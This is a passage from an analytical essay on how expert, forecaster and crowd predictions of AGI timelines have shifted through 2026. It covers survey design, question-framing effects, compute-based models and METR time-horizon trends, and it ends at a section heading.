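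Over the next 14 months, by contrast, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 14 years, or 37 percent. The 2022 survey closed in August, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that researchers' expected date for full automation of labour, meaning every occupation, also moved, from 2164 to 2116. (Researchers give much later dates for this than for HLMI, largely because of how the questions are worded.) The wait fell from 142 years to 93, a cut of 35 percent, which is almost the same proportion as for HLMI. A researcher who decided that AI was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought, and changed nothing else, would shorten every wait by a third. Researchers seem to have changed their dates more for tasks close to what ChatGPT does. They had expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller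 in about 2038, and now said about 2030, which cuts the wait by more than half.

Some of the shift in timelines may come from a change in who answered the surveys. AI Impacts got 738 responses in 2022. In 2023 it added four more publication venues, contacted around 20,000 researchers and got 2,778 responses, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than others did. If the new venues brought in more of them, the median forecast would have moved earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

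Most of the shift probably came from experts changing their minds, not from AI Impacts surveying a wider group. The wider group gave similar answers on extinction risk, so the newcomers don't seem to have been very different, though this is weak evidence about their timelines. A wider invitation list also seems unlikely to have cut the predicted wait for an AI-written bestseller by more than half.

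Another common worry, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists among the weaknesses of expert surveys, is that people who are excited about AI are more likely to answer. AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied in 2023 and found that those educated in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to take part as the average researcher. A representative sample might therefore have given a date slightly before 2047. But that check covers only background, so it wouldn't show whether the people who replied were more enthusiastic about AI.

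The surveys' dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves into one, and that both steps involve judgement calls. The 2047 date is when the merged curve crosses 50 percent, which may not be the date the median respondent would give. Using the same method every time should make the change between surveys more reliable than the dates themselves.

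The 2023 curve also gives a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, researchers who have learned nothing else should move their median to the year in which the old curve reached 55 percent. The curve rises by an average of about 2 percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047, so the new median would be around 2050. If a survey at the end of 2027 still gave a median of 2047, that would mean researchers had come to expect slightly faster AI progress.

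### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP, a three-year project described in *Introducing LEAP*, to survey the same people repeatedly, so that changes in the panel's answers mostly reflect people changing their minds. The surveys began in June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, and answers a new set of questions most months.

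The experts put more effort into their answers than respondents to most surveys do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts, while AI Impacts' survey takes about 15 minutes. Most of the superforecasters earned that title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments in the early 2010s, and the rest earned it on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record is in predicting events such as elections and wars over months or a few years, so it is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a technology decades ahead.

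The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time in its eighth survey wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question, first asked in summer 2025, was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Lower levels of the scale cover technologies of the decade and the century, Level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is for one comparable to the rise of humans. The institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

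The experts' mean rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose by 0.39, closing about half of the gap with the experts, while the public's rose by only 0.07. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level went from 38 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". By spring, experts and superforecasters gave almost identical probabilities, with experts putting 24 percent on Level 9 and 11 percent on Level 10.

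The passage of time alone can't explain these increases. The question has a fixed date, so nine uneventful months should have lowered the answers a little, because AI would have had less time to reach the higher levels. A change in the sample can't explain the increases either, because the same people answered both times, though the views of people who left the panel may have changed differently.

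The institute also found that 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, but one point on this scale is large, the distance from credit cards to electricity. Over the nine months, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. If strong evidence had driven these changes, more of them would probably have gone in the same direction. Some were probably imprecise answers to a difficult question.

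LEAP's dates for AGI come from the same wave, so there is no earlier answer to compare them with. The median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups thought 80 percent likely. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two gives a 50 percent chance by about 2057.

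The gap between the researchers' 2047 and LEAP's 2050 doesn't show that experts became more cautious between 2023 and 2026. HLMI, unlike LEAP's AGI, includes physical tasks, AI Impacts asked its respondents to suppose that science continues without disruption, and LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers.

LEAP's panelists also forecast when they would agree with each other. Questions of this type are easy to misread, and after LEAP's launch the institute corrected its report because a reader found an error in how it had presented the answers to one of them.

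### Metaculus

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked its users when someone will build and announce the first general AI system. To count, the system has to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. This is much easier than doing every job better and more cheaply than people, so the Metaculus date is, as expected, earlier than the researchers'.

The speed of the change is more surprising. In the year to spring 2023, the median answer moved from 2057 to 2031. Drift alone would have moved it later, by about a year if users thought the yearly chance was constant. The median wait fell by 77 percent, about twice the percentage drop among AI researchers over much the same period.

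The way Metaculus collects forecasts probably exaggerates such swings. Users can answer or revise whenever they like, and the site gives more weight to recent forecasts. A burst of AI news attracts new respondents, whose answers count for more than those of users who haven't come back. Shifts in the median therefore combine changes of opinion with changes in who is answering, and separating the two requires tracking each user's forecasts. Researchers' dates also moved earlier, in a survey that people can't join on impulse, which suggests that much of the change in opinion was real but that the Metaculus median overstates its size.

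After moving earlier, the Metaculus date moved later during 2025, as FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows. Several well-known forecasters also moved their dates later that year.

### Forecasters who publish their own dates

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI tools for research and forecasting, charted the AGI dates forecast by 13 named people, by Metaculus and by FutureSearch itself. The 13 people include Kokotajlo, Todd, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. FutureSearch looked for people who had published at least two forecasts with specific dates and some range of uncertainty, and who defined AGI roughly as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

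Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these experts moved their dates earlier. Over the rest of 2025, several moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo, his co-author Eli Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Todd moved his earlier in that period. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated their dates moved them earlier.

That unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. People whose views haven't changed have little reason to publish a new date, so the chart misses most cases where someone reconsidered and kept the same forecast. FutureSearch also chose people it thought had good track records, and admitted that some of them fit its definition only loosely. The forecasters all watch the same model releases and read each other's work, so a dozen of them moving together is closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

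Part of the 2025 delay in timelines came simply from another year passing without AGI. Someone who expected AGI in three years and learned nothing new during the year should have moved their date later by up to a year. Kokotajlo moved further. In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. Around the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its programmers, which should arrive before AGI. Kokotajlo's date for AGI had therefore presumably slipped by well over two years in about one.

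Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give a plausible reason in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared a year of results with the numbers in *AI 2027* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people, during 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

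Over the same year, AI beat most other people's forecasts. Todd's benchmark forecasts from August 2025 were higher than most of the LEAP panel's, and two of them still turned out much too low. The same results disappointed the people who had expected the most and surprised nearly everyone else. So a forecaster who lengthened their timeline in 2025 may have responded to the evidence as sensibly as one who shortened theirs, and the direction of a revision doesn't show whether progress was fast or slow.

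In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo brought the date for replacing programmers forward by about a year and a half, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved by a similar amount. Drift would have pushed the date slightly later, so it explains none of the revision. The reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues gave included the faster doubling of METR's time horizon. After seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, Kokotajlo also lowered the estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one. That difference is about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the rate Kokotajlo now assumed. If time horizons keep doubling steadily, about a third of the revision came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, and the rest came mostly from measurements.

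In November the whole group settled on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than replacing programmers. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had projected for five months later. Yet their preliminary count in July had put measurable progress at only about 75 percent of the scenario's pace. Both results can be right, because the scenario may have been too optimistic about benchmarks and revenue but too cautious about how soon AI would help build better AI. The date a forecaster gives therefore depends heavily on which measure they trust.

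Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to around 2030 and back in less than two years, but the range around it was very wide. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2195, and Lifland's range ran from 2028 to 2165. Someone that uncertain can reasonably move their median by two or three years on moderate evidence.

News coverage tends to leave out the later part of the range. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year". Someone whose median is 2035 could also accept that statement, because "as soon as" gives an early possibility.

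Not all well-known forecasters have short timelines. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away, while Lifland's median was around 2031 for part of this period. People with short and long timelines seem to disagree more about what high benchmark scores will lead to than about next year's scores, which may be why a year of benchmark results did so little to bring them together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made about equally accurate predictions for 2025 as those who expected it later.

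### Which groups are steady

The Metaculus crowd's forecasts have been the most volatile, partly because people join and leave. AI researchers' forecasts look steady for six years and then change sharply in one, but two surveys six years apart show only the net change. The researchers' date could have moved earlier after GPT-3 and later again before 2022 without the surveys detecting it. Kokotajlo and Lifland aim to update every quarter, so their smaller shifts are public too. If AI Impacts had surveyed them only in early 2025 and November 2026, it would have found that Kokotajlo's forecast had barely changed.

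Measuring change in calendar years also makes people who predict distant dates look more volatile. In 2023, researchers shortened their expected wait for HLMI by 14 years, or 37 percent. In early 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his expected wait for automated programmers by less than two years, but this was a slightly larger proportional change, at over 40 percent.

LEAP's panelists look the steadiest of the expert groups, and LEAP is the only survey here that followed the same people. But their answers span only nine months, and they rated AI's impact by a fixed year on a scale that stops at 10. They gave their AGI dates before the summer's and autumn's results in mathematics, so asking that question again would show whether they are as steady about dates.

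## How much of a forecast comes from the way the question is asked?

For dates decades away, the wording of the question can change a forecast more than a year of AI news does. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. That 69-year gap is more than five times the 13-year shift in the date for tasks between 2022 and 2023.

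### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) assigned the questions at random, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full report on that survey. They used answers from 1,714 people on tasks and 774 on occupations. Because the assignment was random, the gap very likely comes from the questions themselves rather than from one group being more optimistic.

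The order of the dates is stranger than the size of the gap. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the date for automating every occupation should be no later than the date for automating every task. Yet the researchers put it later, and they also gave later dates for automating just two occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, than for automating every task.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap between the tasks and occupations forecasts. They write that it looks like a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event, but that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as that closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs would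 be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

The line about disruption seems unlikely to account for a 69-year gap. The earlier questions may have mattered more, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate already has a late date in mind. This is a guess, since the survey didn't test the two differences separately.

The survey also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level while they had worked in it. Grace and colleagues then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate, which put the median area at human level in 19 years. This indirect estimate is close to the 24-year forecast for tasks and far from the 93-year forecast for occupations. It slightly favours the tasks date, though nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before AI could do everything.

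### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues split respondents again, also at random. Half saw three probabilities and gave the number of years until each applied. The other half saw three periods and gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within each. Adamczewski published the median raw answers:

| | Years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for occupations) |
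|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

In forecasts about tasks, people asked to name a year expected even odds in 20 years. People asked to name a probability gave a 30 percent chance at 20 years and reached even odds only at 40. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the times to even odds were 17 and 34 years, still a factor of two apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

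One possible reason is that each format supplies half of the answer. A question that asks when the chance will reach 90 percent implies that it will get there at some point, while a question about the next ten years lets a doubter write zero. (The 40 years in the tasks question was a mistake in an early survey, which the researchers kept so that later surveys would match.)

The 2047 date combines the two question formats. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions to the answers and averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. If the survey had used only one format, the headline date would have been about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the format.

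Averaging also gives a lot of influence to people who think the milestone will never arrive. If a fifth of respondents say "never", the average can't pass 80 percent, however sure the rest are. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the average curve for occupations doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

Adamczewski preferred to take the median probability for each year and pool the two questions, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Part of the reason for pooling was that readers pick one date and forget the other. Of seven articles that cited the survey's dates, six gave only the tasks date and one gave both. Pooling stops people from choosing the date they like, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups who answered different questions, and it would change if the survey had weighted them differently. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call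 expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable", which seems right for the exact year.

### Round numbers

Nearly all the medians in the table are multiples of five, which suggests that respondents were giving rough estimates. So when someone answers "20 years" in two surveys in a row, they may be doing so out of habit rather than because they believe the yearly chance is constant.

Round numbers can also make a group's views look more stable than they are. The researchers' median probability that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who answered at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median didn't change because so many people answered 5 percent.

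People's preference for round numbers can exaggerate the effect of a question's wording. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 percent, but it was 10 percent when the question specified that the cause was humans losing control of AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. But different people answered the two questions, and if few people wrote 7 or 8 percent, a small difference between the groups would be enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

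### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect of this kind also concerns extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presented a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 15 million. Five percent is 1 in 20, so the two answers differ by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2 percent and 1 in 30 million, which differ by a factor of 600,000.

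Besides changing the format, the follow-up showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Both medians were fairly close to the president example, so people may have used the examples as reference points. To separate the effect of the examples from that of the format, someone would have to show the examples to people answering in percentages and leave them out for people answering in odds.

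Asking for a percentage and asking for odds both influence the answer. Percentages draw attention to whole numbers from 1% to 99%, all far above one in a million. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes how some readers judge odds of "1 in X" by the size of X, and so take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

AI Impacts argues that this finding doesn't undermine the researchers' 5 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. In October 2025, Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, knew of only one study that had found such an effect.

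The point about whole numbers rules out rounding, but people may still have no number in mind until the question gives them a scale. The graduates' 5 percent wasn't one in a million rounded up either, and it still disappeared when the scale changed. The point about researchers who had thought about the subject is stronger. One of the institute's employees similarly argued that experts mostly arrived with considered views and so were harder to sway, but admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The follow-up tested only the public, so how much less experts' answers would change is still unknown.

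Forecasts of dates seem to depend less on the question's format than estimates of tiny probabilities do, since changing the format changed the researchers' expected wait by only a factor of two. People have a much better sense of what 20 years means than of what 1 in 15 million means.

### What share of the panel, or what chance?

Even a clear question can produce a misleading result if the report describes the answers wrongly. In its first survey wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for reality. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported these predicted shares as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance of the slow one.

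Bouchard (2025) objected in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that the panelists had forecast shares of a vote, not probabilities. A prediction that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. If *p* is a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid, then

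expected share voting "rapid" = *p* × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − *p*) × (share if it is not)

One panelist might give rapid progress a 5 percent chance and expect 85 percent of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to do so if it doesn't, because people disagree about what they are seeing. That panelist's expected share of "rapid" votes would be 23 percent. Another might give rapid progress a 30 percent chance, expect 70 percent to vote "rapid" if it happens and 3 percent if it doesn't, and also arrive at 23 percent. So the published figure was compatible with very different beliefs about how likely rapid progress is.

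Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, at first defended the use of probabilities. Nobody can measure objectively which scenario has come true, so the institute relies on the panel's later verdict, which also lets it reward accurate forecasts. That is a reasonable way to settle a vague question, but the share of panelists who choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. Another critic, who writes as titotal, also pressed the point, and by 2 December the institute had changed the wording in both the report and its announcement. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

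Bouchard also objected that the lowest option already assumed a lot of progress, which might pull answers upwards. In that option, the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. There was no option for stagnation. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

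AI now often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so that part of the slow scenario no longer looks ambitious. This doesn't settle whether the menu influenced the answers, because a misleading menu can push people towards the truth by luck. Giving a random half of the panel a lower bottom option would test this. Murphy said that LEAP was running tests of framing, but didn't say whether this was one of them.

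### Which comparisons over time survive

If a question's wording adds the same bias every time, comparing answers to the same question across surveys removes much of it. The shift toward earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys shows up clearly in such comparisons. Among respondents asked to name a year, the 50 percent date for tasks moved about 12 years earlier (confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years). Even the format that gave the later dates in 2023 implied a shorter wait than the two formats combined had in 2022. The occupations question gave a very different date, but its wait also shrank by about a third.

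These surveys questioned different people, but that seems to have had little effect on the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences and those from the newly added venues gave dates for tasks about three months apart.

The change between 2016 and 2022 is much less certain, and even its direction depends on the wording. The forecast date for tasks moved a year earlier, while the date for occupations moved from the late 2130s to 2164. Some of this movement may be noise, since only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

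*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. The survey could have shown how individuals had revised their dates, but it asked about machines that could do *almost all economically relevant* tasks, while the 2016 survey had asked about *every* task. Because the definition changed, a person's two answers can't be compared directly.

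LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 avoids both problems because the same people answered it twice. But using the same scale both times may have pulled the answers towards the same place and hidden some of the change. Figures supplied in a questionnaire can also go out of date, as a revenue figure did in a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Repeating such a question word for word would repeat the error.

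Comparisons between different surveys are the weakest, because a change in format or in how analysts combine answers could by itself move a date by more than the three years between the researchers' 2047 and the LEAP experts' 2050.

Researchers can measure a format's effect by asking the same people the same thing in both formats. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,147 people, who each answered two sets of forecasting questions in the first of five rounds and again in the last, with the formats swapped. Asking AI researchers for both a year and a probability, some weeks apart, would show how much of the gap between 17 and 34 years remains when the same person answers both ways.

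## What evidence do forecasters base their dates on?

Forecasters who explain their AI dates usually cite the computing power behind AI, the trend in what AI can do, the history of earlier technologies, or the obstacles to automating real work. They can calculate a date from computing power or capability trends with simple arithmetic, but they mostly use history and obstacles to move a date earlier or later.

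### Computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the landmark forecast of this kind. As Astral Codex Ten's retrospective blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AGI and how fast the computation available to AI developers was growing. GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

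Nobody knew how much computing power AGI would require, so Cotra made several guesses from biology. One used the computing power of a human brain, and another used all the computation animal brains had done over the course of evolution. A weighted average of the guesses, combined with the growth rate of available computing power, gave a median date in the early 2050s.

Spending on AI and the price of computation then went roughly as Cotra had assumed, even though the forecast predates most of the data-centre boom. But Cotra greatly underestimated improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same result with less computation. Cotra assumed that better algorithms made computation 30 percent more productive each year, while Epoch AI later estimated about 200 percent, a tripling. The computation needed for a given result halves about every 32 months at 30 percent and in under eight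 months at 200 percent.

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper on how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That amount had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test but not to a system that nobody has built. Later research found that the speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra had said that algorithms were the least researched part of the model.

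A crude version of the model, with constant growth, shows how much this one number matters:

years to AGI = log(computation needed ÷ computation used now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about twelve factors of ten. Cotra's assumptions imply growth of 3.6 times a year, which would close the gap in 21.6 years and bring AGI around 2042. Raising only the algorithms figure from 30 to 200 percent increases growth to 8.3 times a year and moves the date to 2033. Epoch AI's full set of numbers implies growth of 10.7 times a year and a date of 2032. A tenfold error in the computation that AGI needs would move Cotra's date by less than two years. The growth rate therefore affects the date much more than the strange biological guesses that critics spent a lot of effort on.

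The full models behave similarly. In 2023 Tom Davidson, another forecaster, added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but that agreement doesn't confirm the model, and nobody can check the biological guesses until AGI arrives.

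Cotra's model also understated the uncertainty, giving less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single numbers for quantities such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is based on what AI models can already do. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then runs each AI model on each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent.

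The horizon measures how hard a task is, and when AI models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

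To get a date, a forecaster also needs the horizon that the milestone requires and the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

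People who extended the long-run trend have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 12 hours by November 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, according to reporting by The Information summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

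Even forecasters who adjusted for the recent speed of progress underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this forecast was much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. A separate group measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and expected them to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

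Forecasters have also overestimated progress at times. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by that August, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours.

Time horizon measurements have become less certain as horizons have grown. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its enlarged set and estimated the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 135 days per doubling it would shift a forecast by about five months. As with Cotra's model,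 an error in the level affects the forecast less than an error in the growth rate.

A bigger worry is that each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that can do the 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing the 30-minute ones, while getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. This could have made the trend look too fast while models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. But growth sped up afterwards, so the fast growth doesn't seem to have depended on this effect.

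### From three hours to eight

LEAP's forecasts allow a direct comparison with the trend. On 8 May 2026, three days before the spring survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent success for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Reaching 8 hours from there takes log₂(480 ÷ 186) = 1.37 doublings.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Time to reach 8 hours | Date |
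|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Since 2019 | 287 days | February 2027 |
| 135 days | 2025 | 185 days | November 2026 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 150 days | October 2026 |

LEAP's medians, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, are later than all three dates.

The doubling times of 210 and 135 days are for horizons at 50 percent success, and the 3.6 months presumably is too, since that is METR's usual headline measure. LEAP asked about horizons at 80 percent success. METR considers the two trends very similar, and a rough check supports this. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the record was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened in April. That is one doubling about every 139 days, although METR enlarged its task set in between. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* discusses a more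 recent divergence between the two measures and suggests that noise may have inflated the latest 50 percent figures.

It is also unfair to judge the panel against a result that most of them probably hadn't seen. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the trend reaches 8 hours in March 2027 if it doubles every 135 days, or in September 2027 if it doubles every 210 days. On that basis, the superforecasters' date was only about a year later than the slower trend's, but the experts' date was still about three years later.

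The experts' short-term answers followed the trend closely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median for the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling every 216 days. But going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in mid-2030 implies a doubling every 34 months. Together, the two medians imply that the trend holds for eight months and then slows almost fivefold. The medians may come from different people, and someone unsure whether the trend will last can reasonably give a late date. Still, that is a sharp slowdown to expect without a particular reason.

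One possible reason is that METR might not be able to measure such long horizons. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon. At that ratio, a model with an 8-hour horizon at 80 percent would have a 44-hour horizon at 50 percent, far beyond the limit. Someone who doubted that METR would build harder tasks in time could have answered 2030 without expecting AI progress to slow down. Others may have assumed that fast growth doesn't last.

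METR built harder tasks, and the forecast of 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026 was too low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If Astra's work-week horizon is for 50 percent success, applying GPT-5's ratio of 80 percent to 50 percent horizons would put Astra's 80 percent horizon at about 7 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons and got 26.7 hours at 80 percent for the best model on 1 September. Even the lower estimate is about twice what the experts expected, and models have probably reached the 8-hour milestone or will within months.

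### Earlier technologies

A forecaster can also ignore AI's abilities and ask how long comparable things have taken. This method, called *reference-class forecasting*, starts with a *base rate*, which is how often something happened in similar past cases.

For something that has never happened, a classic approach is Laplace's rule. Suppose the yearly chance of success is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start. After *n* years without success, the probability of going another *m* years without it is

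(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1 + *m*)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the median wait after *n* years without success is *n* + 1 more years. Counting from the founding of the field of AI in 1956, 70 years without AGI gives a median wait of 71 more, until 2097. Someone who thinks the serious attempt began with AlexNet in 2012 gets 15 more years, until 2041. The rule doesn't determine which starting year to use. It also uses no information about progress, so it would give the same dates whether the best AI could do one-minute tasks or one-week tasks.

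Base rates also fail when a new kind of solver takes up a problem. The Millennium Prize problems date from 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of the seven by December 2024. At that rate, the median date for the next solution was about 2042. The AI researchers' date of 2054 proved about 28 years too late. Someone could reach roughly that date by starting from the mathematicians' record and adding time for AI to catch up. But that record covered only human solvers, so it was no guide to how fast AI would solve such problems.

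Histories of past technologies often describe how long adoption took. Factories took about four decades after the first power stations to run mostly on electric motors. That is a good reason to expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but forecasts of HLMI and LEAP's AGI shouldn't include time for adoption, because both terms are about what machines can do.

### Obstacles to automating real work

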